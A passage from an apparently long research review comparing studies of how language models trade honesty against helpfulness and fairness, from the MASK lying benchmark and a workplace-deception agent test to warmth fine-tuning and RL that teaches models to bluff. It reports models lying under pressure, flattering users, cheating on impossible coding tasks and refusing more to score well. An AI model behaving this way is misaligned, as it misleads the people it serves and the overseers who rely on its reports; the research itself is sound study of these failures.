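where λ is the weight on helpfulness, from 0 to 1.

| The guide's sentence | Honesty | Tourist picks | Helpfulness | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Green is worth +2" | +1 | green striped | +1 | 1 |
| "Spotted is worth +1" | +1 | blue spotted | −1 | 1 − 2λ |
| "Striped is worth +1" | −1 | green striped | +1 | 2λ − 1 |

"Green is worth +2" is at least as good as any other sentence at every λ, so choosing it doesn't show the guide's priorities. Without that sentence, the guide has to choose between a true sentence that misleads the tourist and a false one that helps, and the false one scores higher whenever λ is above 0.5.

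Real choices are noisy, so Liu and colleagues assume that the guide picks each sentence with a probability proportional to exp(β*U*). A larger β means that the guide picks the sentence with the higher *U* more often. With λ = 0.3 and β = 2, the guide picks the true sentence over the false one 83 percent of the time. But λ = 0.4 and β = 4 would also give 83 percent, so the researchers need choices from many patches of mushrooms to estimate both λ and β.

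The estimate of λ also depends on the scale of the tastiness scores. If every score were twice as large, lying would be the better choice from λ = ⅓ upwards. Values of λ can therefore be used to compare models on the same test, but a λ of 0.5 doesn't mean that a model values honesty and helpfulness equally in general.

### Human feedback and reasoning in the models of 2023

Liu and colleagues first let seven models choose among 30 sentences, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives the percentage that were true and the percentage that were helpful. "Feedback" marks versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the score comes from people's preferences between answers.

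| Model | True: at once → after reasoning | Helpful: at once → after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63 → 55 | 61 → 60 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, feedback | 91 → 57 | 72 → 83 |
| Llama 2 70B | 41 → 56 | 51 → 87 |
| Llama 2 70B, feedback | 59 → 57 | 74 → 94 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 → 96 | 66 → 73 |
| GPT-4 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 91 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 → 100 | 89 → 90 |

Human feedback raised both honesty and helpfulness when the models answered immediately, but when they reasoned first, it made almost no difference to honesty (55 versus 57 percent for Mixtral, 56 versus 57 percent for Llama).

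Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more helpful, often at the expense of honesty. The effect is clearest in the feedback-trained Mixtral. With reasoning, its estimated λ rose from 0.50 to 0.85, and the share of its false sentences that helped the tourist rose from 48 to 81 percent. But only 62.5 percent of its immediate answers followed the required format, compared with 94 percent of its answers after reasoning, so the figures with and without reasoning describe somewhat different sets of answers.

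Some of the false sentences also look like mistakes. In one example from the paper, Mixtral correctly adds −1 for green and +2 for spotted to get +1 for the whole mushroom, then tells the tourist that green is worth +1. "Spotted is worth +2" would have been true and just as helpful. In another, to recommend a striped red mushroom, Llama falsely says that stripes are worth +2. The patch also contains a bad striped mushroom, and "Red is worth +1" would have been both true and more useful. GPT-4, which was better at the task, almost never said anything false.

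In a second experiment, the guide could only say a given sentence or stay silent. The base version of Mixtral (before feedback training) had a λ of 1.00, which would suggest total disregard for truth, and the feedback-trained version had a λ of 0.08. Base Mixtral seems to have chosen sentences almost indiscriminately. Of the sentences it said, 30 percent were true and 60 percent were helpful, compared with 31 and 59 percent for base Llama 2, which said every sentence it was given. Base Mixtral's λ of 1.00 therefore probably reflects a test set with more helpful sentences than true ones.

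GPT-4 Turbo had clearer priorities, but a prompt could reverse them. When it reasoned first, 94 percent of the sentences it chose were true. When the prompt also said that its job was to get tourists tasty mushrooms and that it was allowed to lie, the figure fell to 44 percent and λ rose from 0.06 to 0.75. The results were similar when it was given the role of an estate agent or a waiter.

### Pleasing someone instead of helping them

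Sycophancy usually doesn't help the user, whereas a lie about mushrooms can leave the tourist better off. A user who thinks London is the capital of France gains nothing when an assistant agrees. In such cases, telling the truth conflicts with pleasing the user. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this conflict with a model of polite speech in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*.

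In their test, someone has baked a cake and asks for an opinion, and the speaker's real opinion is a rating from one to five stars. The speaker picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing", and the researchers fit three weights to the choices:

*U* = ω₁ × informing + ω₂ × pleasing + ω₃ × appearing.

Informing is how well the reply lets the baker infer the true rating. Pleasing is how high a rating the baker will infer. Appearing is how well the reply conveys the mix of frankness and kindness that the speaker wants to be known for. Another number, φ, represents this mix and ranges from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all frankness).

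Models with a small reasoning budget had a φ about 0.23 higher than models without reasoning, so reasoning was associated with greater frankness. For Google and OpenAI, the comparison is between two different models (such as GPT-4o and o4-mini), so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

Murthy and colleagues then told the models to make the listener feel good rather than give informative feedback. The weights on informing and pleasing were low, φ fell, and the weight on appearing was high. They propose this pattern as a signature of sycophancy, in which the speaker puts more weight on seeming kind than on the listener's feelings. They have shown it only in models told to flatter, and suggest checking for it in models trained to be sycophantic.

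The researchers also tracked two small open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, as they were trained further on human or synthetic preferences. Models put more weight on informing when the dataset was built to reward truthfulness and instruction-following than when it was built around helpfulness and harmlessness, which tended to lead to more weight on pleasing. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. Still, Qwen put more weight on informing than Llama did, whichever data the researchers used. Both models had been through instruction training before the experiment, so the difference could come from that stage or from pretraining.

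### When honesty has a price

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning made models more honest, contrary to the pattern in the mushroom task. The study tested Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Olmo 3 and Gemini 3 Flash on dilemmas in which honesty carried a penalty. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option in about 80 percent of cases, and less often as the penalty grew. With reasoning, they favoured it more often, and longer reasoning generally increased the rate further.

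The two results can both be right. The guide's lie benefits the person who hears it, while the user who accepts undeserved praise gains at a teammate's expense. More reasoning could make a model attend more closely to everyone affected, which would favour the guide's kind lie but not the user's silence in the office. Yuan and colleagues also measured which action a model recommends, and a model can advise a user to keep quiet, which is dishonest, without deceiving that user.

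The written reasoning did not fully explain the choices. When another model read the reasoning without its conclusion, it correctly identified 97 percent of the cases that ended in honest advice but only 53 percent, about chance, of those that ended in deception.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) set honesty against the adviser's own interest in eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model advised someone whose best action differed from the one the adviser would prefer, like a shop assistant who earns more by selling the expensive product. Game theory predicts vague advice in this situation, because the listener would discount anything precise. The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows, and stressing payoff or honesty in the prompt made little difference.

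That suggests a strong habit of informing people, stronger than GPT-4 Turbo's in the forest, though some of it may be a failure to work out the strategy. When the researchers told the models how many levels of vagueness the theory called for, the models without reasoning training almost never produced a correct message, while the reasoning models succeeded in 20 to 99 percent of cases. The measure, mutual information, also records how much a listener could learn from a message, not whether it is true, so an adviser that always added ten to the real figure would get a perfect score.

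### Pressure to contradict a belief

Liu and colleagues gave the guide all the facts, so any false sentence contradicted something in the prompt. MASK also covers facts that the model learned in training, which is why it needs the neutral questions about the model's belief.

One proposition in the test by Ren and colleagues concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 percent. A campaign office might ask the model for a leaflet saying that poverty has fallen below 5 percent. A language model judge reads the leaflet and the model's neutral answers separately and turns each into a value for the proposition. Ordinary code then compares the values. "Some people say it is below 5 percent" counts as no clear statement. On 150 examples, the automatic results matched the researchers' hand labels 86.4 percent of the time.

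The prompts apply six kinds of pressure, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises in a table:

- known facts, which the situation gives the model a reason to deny
- facts stated privately in the system prompt, with encouragement to tell the user something else
- doubling down on a falsehood the model has already told
- invented statistics
- unfinished drafts that contain falsehoods and need continuing
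- open requests for disinformation

Among ten widely used models of early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2. Researchers later used the same scores to test whether activation steering could make a misaligned model more honest.

Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had told the truth. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's label in 83.6 percent of cases. So the model could usually identify its own lies, which would be hard to explain if it had not known the facts.

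MASK does not score helpfulness, but in many of its tests the model has to lie to do what it is told. The campaign office, for example, gets its leaflet only if the model writes something false. A model that disobeys or evades can therefore lie less often without being any more inclined to tell the truth. Adding an instruction to be honest cut lying by 12.2 percentage points in the smallest Llama 2 model and 8.8 points in the next size up. Ren and colleagues don't report whether those models still did the legitimate part of the task.

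DeepSeek's R1 and V3 were built on the same base model. R1 lied in 42.9 percent of examples and V3 in 53.5 percent, but R1 gave away less than V3 in all of Li and Shirado's games. If both differences are real, the models' later training left R1 more honest and less generous than V3, which would be unexpected if the two traits rose and fell together. However, this is only one pair of models, R1 cooperated slightly more than V3 in Affonso's games, and R1 may have lied less because it evaded more.

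### Three demands in one meeting

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) places agents in a conflict that develops over a conversation, without ever telling them to lie. Four employees have their personal agents divide two tasks on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each task needs one of the two data scientists, Alice and Carol, and Bob has to work on the first task. Private messages show that both women refuse to work with him because of harassment and have asked colleagues to keep this secret. Another agent chairs the discussion and presses everyone for concrete reasons.

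Alice's agent can invent a reason, reveal the secret, refuse to explain or give up the second task. Of 140 agents running on seven open-weight models, 135 pursued the second task. Of these, 41 made false claims, mostly about their employee's suitability, and another 66 presented a true but irrelevant reason as the real one. The other 28 did not deceive anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 made false claims less often (2 and 4 of 20 agents).

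Confidentiality conflicted with honesty. With no instruction about secrets, 71 percent of the agents revealed the employee's wish to avoid Bob and 38 percent avoided deception altogether. Under a strict confidentiality instruction, 1 percent revealed it and 21 percent avoided deception altogether. Adding "never lie on Alice's behalf" did not reduce false claims, which 30 of 100 agents made with the added line and 28 made without it.

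A single honesty score would not describe GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3 well, because each model's behavior changed with the version of the meeting. In the main version, GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 deceived in every case. In another version, the models could use a colleague's movable appointment as a ready-made excuse. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 8 of 10 runs, and Kimi K3 seldom did. Taraz and colleagues note that the excuse version also had stricter secrecy rules, which may explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's change.

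Only one of the two women can have the second task, so it is also a scarce good. Both agents wanted it in 65 runs, and one gave way in 11 of them. Giving way is a form of resource sharing, but it is a poor test of generosity because the agent that gives way sends its own employee to work with a man who harassed her. Comparing the honesty of agents that gave way with that of agents that did not would still show whether honesty and sharing go together in a single setting, without new runs.

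### Training a model to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, changed the models themselves, whereas the tests above observe existing models or change their prompts. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, and told it to preserve every fact. They then fine-tuned five models on the result: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. To confirm that the models had become warmer, they measured how much more likely their text was to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said".

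The tests were trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and the disinformation items from MASK. Error rates rose on all four:

| Test | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 5.2 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

When a user asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, the warm Llama 70B responded that it was glad the user had asked and that many products sometimes contain it.

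The abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the average rise on plain questions was about 7. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer, and 12.1 points when the user stated a wrong answer and was also emotional. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, keeps the range of 10 to 30 points but softens the claim in the title to "can".

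More than half of the 11-point gap was there before the user said anything false. Roughly 4 points came from sycophancy in the strict sense, giving in to a user's stated belief. Those points are better evidence about honesty, because a model that answers correctly until the user suggests something else evidently had the right answer available. A wrong answer to a plain trivia question may just be a mistake, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not check the models' beliefs separately as MASK does.

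### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the purpose of the training. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warm models scored about the same as before on general knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, but the effect was still 6.99 points after controlling for length.

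In the most informative control, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a terse, neutral "cold" style and trained two of the models on them in the same way. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also raised errors, but less consistently than fine-tuning did.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) objects that the experiment still lacks a neutral control, a model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. The cold models only partly make up for the missing control. Suppose that training on old ChatGPT replies by itself raises the error rate by 4 points, and that a terse style lowers it by 4. The cold models would then show no increase in errors, and readers would wrongly blame warmth for errors that the training data caused.

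The rewriting may also have changed more than tone. Its instructions asked for reassurance and for validation of the user's feelings, and a model trained on thousands of such replies could easily start validating beliefs too. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that ordinary warmth training makes models easier to trick into harmful answers, which the refusal test above did not detect. Their alternative data pair disagreeable users with warm replies that calm the situation, which gives the model examples of being kind to someone without going along with them.

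### Whether warmth is helpfulness

Warmth can be part of helpfulness. Someone who has just lost a parent may want comfort more than information, so a kind reply helps them. But when someone asks about the side effects of a heart drug, kindness affects only the tone of the answer, and a wrong answer is unhelpful however gently the model words it.

In the warmth experiment, the warm models gave worse answers to medical questions from people who wanted correct ones. By the definition used here, that made the models less helpful, so the experiment did not trade honesty for helpfulness. If the missing neutral control would not overturn the result, the experiment shows that training aimed at style can change the content of a model's answers.

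Both accounts of how traits spread can explain this. On the persona account, warm characters in human writing tell white lies, so a model trained to sound like a close friend tends to tell them too. On the habit account, the model learned to validate users and does it most when the conversation resembles its training data, which would fit the larger effect with sad users. Neither explanation shows whether helpfulness and honesty can vary separately. To find out, researchers would have to reward a model for being useful, with no instruction about tone, and then test whether it had become less honest.

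## Reinforcement learning for honesty and fairness compared with training for helpfulness

Jagadeesh and colleagues ran something close to that experiment as a control for a larger one. The larger experiment examined whether rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness and fairness would improve its behaviour on tests that have little to do with the training. To check that the reward was responsible, they trained another version on the same conversations but rewarded it for helpfulness instead.

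The researchers trained the compute-matched baseline only on OpenAI's standard RL data. They trained the trait model from the same starting point but replaced 5 percent of that data with conversations scored for the fifteen traits.

### How a conversation earns a score

The training conversations have the same form as those in the trait suite and cover twelve domains, from medicine to music. A language model wrote the conversations, and the researchers steered it towards situations where neither generic helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be enough.

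In an example for truthfulness, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric and Crohn's disease. The assistant has previously cited a 2020 clinical trial that the user can't find, and the user asks whether it is real. A good response should:

- clearly withdraw the claim about the trial
- contain no invented citations or false precision
- summarise the real evidence, keeping Crohn's disease separate from ulcerative colitis
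- make only claims that the user could check and defend

The paper doesn't specify how such criteria combine into a reward. If each criterion counted equally, a response that insisted the trial was real might score 0. "I can't verify that trial, so please don't cite it" would score 0.75, because it leaves out the remaining evidence. A response that also summarised the evidence correctly would score 1, and RL would make responses like it more likely.

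The third criterion and several of the fifteen traits reward usefulness as much as honesty. These traits include "dense usefulness" (giving a lot of practical value in a short answer) and "situational attunement" (giving help in a form the user can apply right away). The trait reward is therefore partly a reward for helpfulness, and the researchers did not train any version on honesty alone.

### Results on 53 other evaluations

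On new conversations of the same kind, the average score was 0.406 for the baseline and 0.607 for the trait model. Truthfulness rose from 0.371 to 0.542 and universalizable fairness from 0.532 to 0.764. All seven traits tested improved, but the training targeted all seven, so this doesn't show that improving one trait improved the others.

The better evidence comes from 53 public and internal evaluations that researchers built independently of the trait conversations. The trait model beat the baseline on 44 of them, and the mean gain was 9.1 percentage points. It did better on evaluations including MASK, DeceptionBench, School of Reward Hacks and a sycophancy test.

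With 53 comparisons at the usual 5 percent level, two or three would look significant by chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. After the correction, 30 improvements and 3 declines were significant. They don't name the three evaluations where performance declined. If any of them measured helpfulness, that decline would matter more to this report than another gain on a deception test.

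Sixteen of the evaluations use data from real use of OpenAI products. The trait model did better than the baseline on 14 of these, but the mean gain was only 3.6 points. If both means are simple averages, the gain on the other 37 evaluations was about 11.5 points. The artificial tests may therefore overstate how much the training would change everyday behaviour, although the baseline may also have had less room to improve in everyday conversations.

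These results could come from a general improvement in character or from fifteen separate improvements, each affecting the evaluations closest to it. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to train on truthfulness conversations alone and check whether fairness also improved.

### Training on health conversations alone

Jagadeesh and colleagues varied the topic instead of the trait. In one run, the 5 percent were all health conversations. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with a mean gain of 11.3 points. Fourteen of the gains and one decline were significant. The score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, where a higher score means less cheating, the model scored 0.400 and the baseline 0.136. In another run, the researchers left out all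 health and science conversations, and the model still improved on health evaluations.

The largest individual gain the paper lists for this run was in coding, which is far from medical advice. This is hard to reconcile with the view that training instils narrow habits. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in fine-tuning weakened as prompts moved further from the training data.

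The evidence on coding is inconsistent, though. For the main trait model, one table gives a large improvement on the impossible tasks, from 0.145 to 0.364 when neither model refused. An appendix on monitoring reports nearly equal rates of misbehaviour on such tasks, 49.7 percent for the baseline and 47.3 percent for the trait model. The two analyses may define cheating differently, but the paper doesn't explain why their results differ.

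The health run also shows only that good behaviour can spread from one topic to another, not from one trait to another. A model that learned to admit uncertainty about a diagnosis might also report honestly on its code, but honesty alone would explain both. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that several of their tests may depend on a common tendency towards honesty, and they treat this as part of their hypothesis about broad traits. Even if they are right, fairness could still be separate from honesty.

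### The same conversations with a reward for helpfulness

In the most relevant control, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the 5 percent of trait conversations but rewarded generic helpfulness and instruction following. The model did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of the ten evaluations they report for this run, and every *q* value (a *p* value adjusted for the number of tests) was at least 0.75. With the trait reward, it improved significantly on seven of the same ten.

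The gains therefore depended on the reward, since practising on conversations about difficult situations was not enough to produce them. The reward for helpfulness produced no measurable gain in honesty. This result bears on the argument by Askell and colleagues that a perfectly helpful assistant would be honest because people value honesty, though the experiment did not test a perfect assistant.

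But the evidence about honesty is limited, because only one of the ten evaluations, a test of multimodal deception, is specifically about deceiving people. The others cover health, mental health, unnecessary clarifying questions, emotional reliance on the assistant, compliance with the Model Spec and general misalignment. The paper gives no MASK or DeceptionBench score for the run rewarded for helpfulness.

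The paper also does not report whether that run made the model more helpful. Its table of capabilities and instruction following compares only the baseline and the trait model. Some of the ten evaluations partly measure how useful the model's answers are, for example to medical questions, and scores on those did not improve significantly either. Training on the standard data probably already rewarded helpfulness, so using the same kind of reward on another 5 percent may have taught the model very little.

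A double dissociation would require the helpfulness reward to improve only helpfulness and the trait reward to improve only honesty. Neither has been shown, because there is no evidence that the model trained with the helpfulness reward became more helpful, and the model trained with the trait reward also improved on medical questions and other tests of useful answers.

A common factor, general good character, could produce the same results if the trait reward affected it much more strongly than the helpfulness reward did. Suppose the trait reward raises this factor by 10 points and the helpfulness reward raises it by 0.2. Suppose also that each point of the factor adds 1 point to honesty scores and 0.8 to helpfulness scores. The trait reward would then raise honesty by 10 points and helpfulness by 8, while the helpfulness reward would raise them by 0.2 and 0.16, too little to detect.

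The trait reward may also have been more specific than the helpfulness reward. It used criteria written for each conversation, such as withdrawing the claim about the turmeric trial. If the helpfulness reward applied one general standard throughout, it may have given most responses similar scores, and a model learns little from RL when scores hardly differ. A stronger control would have used an equally detailed helpfulness rubric for each conversation and included a test of whether helpfulness rose.

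### Refusals, instruction following and capabilities

The trait model scored 1.2 points higher than the baseline on instruction following, but the 95 percent interval ran from −3.5 to +5.9, so the training could have made the model somewhat worse or somewhat better at following instructions. Scores also rose by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points on software engineering tasks. These tests mainly measure ability, but the results suggest that the training didn't generally damage the model.

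Refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent, an 80 percent increase but only about 12 more refusals per thousand conversations. Across the alignment evaluations, the refusal rate rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent. Some of those evaluations contain requests that a good assistant should refuse, so part of that increase may be appropriate.

An open refusal is honest but doesn't help the person who asked. If a model scores better on deception tests by refusing more often, it has traded some helpfulness for honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores only on items that neither model refused. The table shows the main honesty tests in this comparison, with medical questions added:

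| Test | Refusals, baseline → trait model | Score without refusals, baseline → trait model |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (trait suite) | 2.1% → 3.2% | 0.377 → 0.544 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% → 17.7% | 0.613 → 0.610 |
| Multimodal deception | 8.3% → 15.9% | 0.617 → 0.629 |
| Anti-scheming | 27.3% → 37.4% | 0.549 → 0.551 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% → 30.6% | 0.050 → 0.122 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% → 8.5% | 0.338 → 0.417 |

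Truthfulness on the researchers' own test suite and answers to medical questions still improved clearly. On three of the four outside deception tests, the gain almost disappeared. This comparison excludes MASK and DeceptionBench. Additional refusals could also explain some of the improvement on MASK, because it doesn't count evasion as lying.

The researchers conclude that refusals don't explain the broader gains, because scores still rose on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.110 on average. Seven of those tests come from the trait suite, which resembles the training conversations. Without them, the mean gain falls to 0.061. Most of the remaining gain comes from tests on health, mental health, coding and emotional reliance rather than deception.

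Leaving out refusals could also hide real improvements. If the trait model refuses mainly where the baseline would have deceived someone, leaving them out removes the cases in which the trait model behaved better. The comparison therefore can't show exactly how much of the gain in honesty came from refusals, but it weakens the claim that the trait model became more honest while still attempting the same tasks.

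Honesty and helpfulness can conflict even when the model doesn't refuse. In one example from the paper, a user wants an encyclopedia-style paragraph that presents an airstrike on a hospital as confirmed, although the only sources are neighbourhood videos and activists' statements. The baseline writes that an airstrike caused the explosion and describes the crater. The trait model writes that activists allege an airstrike and that nobody has independently confirmed it. The trait model's paragraph is more honest, but it is not what the user asked for. Readers would be better off with it, and arguably so would the user.

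### Resistance to harmful prompts and fine-tuning

The trait model was also harder to prompt into bad behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues began the conversation with a persona prompt that encouraged inaccurate and misleading medical advice. Across five health and mental health evaluations, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful medical advice raised each model's score by about 0.09, so the trait model was not simply ignoring instructions, which would have made it less helpful.

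The researchers then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far scores fell:

| Evaluation | No RL before fine-tuning | Trait RL before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Model Spec compliance | −0.27 | −0.16 |

In the model without RL, training on bad medical answers worsened behaviour in nearly every area, as research on emergent misalignment would predict. In the trait model, medical answers became almost as bad, but behaviour in other areas worsened much less. Giving good medical help and behaving well in general therefore seem partly separable. The result also suggests that how closely two dispositions are linked can depend on a model's earlier training, so their relationship at one stage of development may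 not predict their relationship at the next.

However, the comparison model had received no RL, so the standard RL data might have provided the same protection without any trait conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated these causes. The right comparison would have been the compute-matched baseline from the main experiment, fine-tuned on the same bad advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds another useful control by pairing each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, which shows how much damage comes from fine-tuning itself.

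Good behaviour before harmful fine-tuning doesn't by itself protect a model. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers changed the pretraining of four models and then fine-tuned each on three harmful datasets. All four became broadly misaligned, including those that had behaved much better beforehand. RL may change a model in a way that pretraining doesn't, so this doesn't contradict the OpenAI result. But finding out whether the protection in that result came from the traits or from RL in general is now more important.

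### OpenAI as evaluator and the search for replications

OpenAI chose the traits, trained the models and ran the evaluations, many of which it had also designed. Public tests such as MASK provide some independence, but outsiders can't easily check the internal ones. The evaluations may also reward the same kinds of answers as the training rubrics. For example, a cautious reply that states its uncertainty could score well on both, whether or not the user needed that caution.

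The researchers appear to have trained each version once. Their error bars reflect variation between test items, so they don't show how much scores would change if someone repeated the training. The run with the helpfulness reward scored close to the baseline on all ten evaluations reported for it. This is rough evidence that chance differences between runs were small on those tests, but it is no guide to the other 43 evaluations.

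A developer can reduce the risk of favouring its own method by testing it on evaluations built only after training. According to the change log for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a revised section identifies which alignment evaluations the company built after training. The revision also includes a warning that finding no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A similar list for the 53 evaluations would make the OpenAI experiment easier to judge.

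No independent group appears to have published a replication. The closest academic experiment is by Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe answers to more than 90 percent of harmful test requests. They then fine-tuned versions of it on 1,000 examples each. Half of the examples were ordinary helpful answers. For the other half, another model had revised answers to harmful requests to follow a written set of principles.

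In the narrow versions, all the harmful requests came from one category, either harassment or illegal acts. Harmful answers still fell across the full range of categories, by about 56 percentage points even in the least successful version. This supports the idea that good behaviour spreads beyond the training topic. But the method was imitation rather than RL, and the starting model was so unsafe that just learning to refuse would have produced a large gain.

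Del Pinal and colleagues also varied the ethical principles. Versions trained on consequentialist answers agreed more with utilitarian statements, while those trained on rule-based answers agreed more with statements about duty. All the versions became safer, so a single good-assistant character can't easily explain this difference. But the evidence comes from the models' self-reported beliefs, which often predict behaviour poorly. The main results include no score for helpfulness, honesty or sharing, so they can't show whether the safer models became less useful.

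### Rewarding honesty alone

Training only for honesty would give a cleaner comparison, but it requires a reward that can identify honest answers. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when a reward can check only one of two possible answers. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short program and decides whether it is correct. If the model says "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and it earns *r* points if a test confirms the failure. If it says "correct", it earns *b* points without any check, so it always earns them for bluffing that a buggy program is correct.

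If the model finds a valid failure with probability *p*, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns *pr* points on average. RL should therefore favour honesty roughly when

*pr*/*b* > 1.

One of the coding models started with *p* = 0.735. With *r* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the ratio is 1.47 and the model should stay honest. With *b* = 0.9, the ratio is about 0.82 and the model should learn to bluff. The full theory also accounts for correct programs, because rewarding the model for answering "correct" on them makes it more likely to give the same answer on buggy ones. None of the researchers' runs with a ratio above 1 ended in bluffing. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because the model became better at finding failures before bluffing took over.

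On a logic task with the same structure, the researchers fitted a linear probe before RL. This simple classifier predicts the true answer from the model's activations. The probe still worked after the model had learned to bluff, so the model had become dishonest without losing the information it needed to answer correctly.

Raising the reward for the honest answer too far also caused problems. At a ratio of 3, the two coding models labeled only 45 and 52 percent of the correct programs as correct. A programmer using either model would waste time looking for bugs that didn't exist. The models could still get a high honesty score, because that score counts only how often they identify buggy programs, so Bottman and Oblomkov report accuracy on correct programs separately.

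They also gave a small model school mathematics problems and rewarded it for saying "I don't know". Before RL, about 70 percent of the answers it gave were correct. At that accuracy, if "I don't know" earns 0.9 points and a correct answer earns 1, the model scores higher on average by not answering. When the reward for correct answers was low enough relative to the reward for "I don't know", the model answered at most a fifth of the problems after training. A developer who wanted a model to admit uncertainty could make it much less helpful this way, even though it could have kept answering and still been honest.

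*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) trained models to solve logic problems that have an answer and to abstain on those that don't. Standard RL collapsed when every attempt received a negative reward, because the model had no successful attempt to learn from. Adding a known correct solution to the attempts made training more stable. Testing both kinds of problem prevents a model from scoring well by always abstaining, but success on the solvable problems depends more on ability than on willingness to help. To compare honesty with helpfulness, researchers would also need to test these models on ordinary requests they could fulfil.

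### Fairness training without a resource test

None of the evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues describe has the model divide or conserve a resource. The training conversations are more relevant to resource sharing, since their business domain includes resource allocation and another domain covers negotiation and repeated interaction among several agents. The paper's introduction also mentions resource allocation as a future use in which beneficial traits could matter.

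The rise in the fairness score reflects more even-handed conversation, which is different from sharing resources. A coding agent built on the trait model might be equally fair in its own use of a shared account, or it might put its user's deadline first, as we would expect from its helpfulness training.

If OpenAI still has the baseline, the trait model and the version rewarded for helpfulness, it could test all three for resource sharing without training another model. A dictator game would show whether either reward changed how much a model gives away when it gains nothing in return. GovSim's shared fishery would show whether a change carried over to a resource that several agents use.

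## Training models to cooperate or to maximise their own payoff

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on economic-game choices that they calculated from a formula. One version learned to maximise its own points. The other learned to give equal weight to its own points and to what would happen if the other player acted the same way.

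### A payoff with a moral term

The formula comes from economic theory, where the two types of player are called *homo economicus* and *homo moralis*. A strategy is worth

*u* = (1 − κ) × *A* + κ × *B*,

where *A* is the number of points the player expects, given its beliefs about the other player, and *B* is the number it would expect if the other player used the same strategy. The self-interested version has κ = 0 and the moral version κ = 0.5.

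In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the other player cooperates with probability *q*, cooperation has *A* = 3*q* and *B* = 3. Defection has *A* = 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* and *B* = 1, because two defectors get 1 point each. With κ = 0.5, cooperation is worth 1.5 + 1.5*q* and defection is worth 1 + 2*q*. The difference is 0.5(1 − *q*), so the moral player prefers cooperation unless the other player is certain to cooperate (*q* = 1), in which case the two options are worth the same.

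Lu and colleagues used a version in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. Each player is equally likely to have either role. They fixed the players' beliefs at the average guesses of human players: 33 percent of people cooperate when moving first, 28 percent return cooperation, and 11 percent cooperate after a defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, four of the eight possible strategies score as follows:

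| Strategy | *A* (self-interested score) | *B* | Moral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.88 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Cooperate first, defect in reply to anything | 1.58 | 2.50 | 2.04 |
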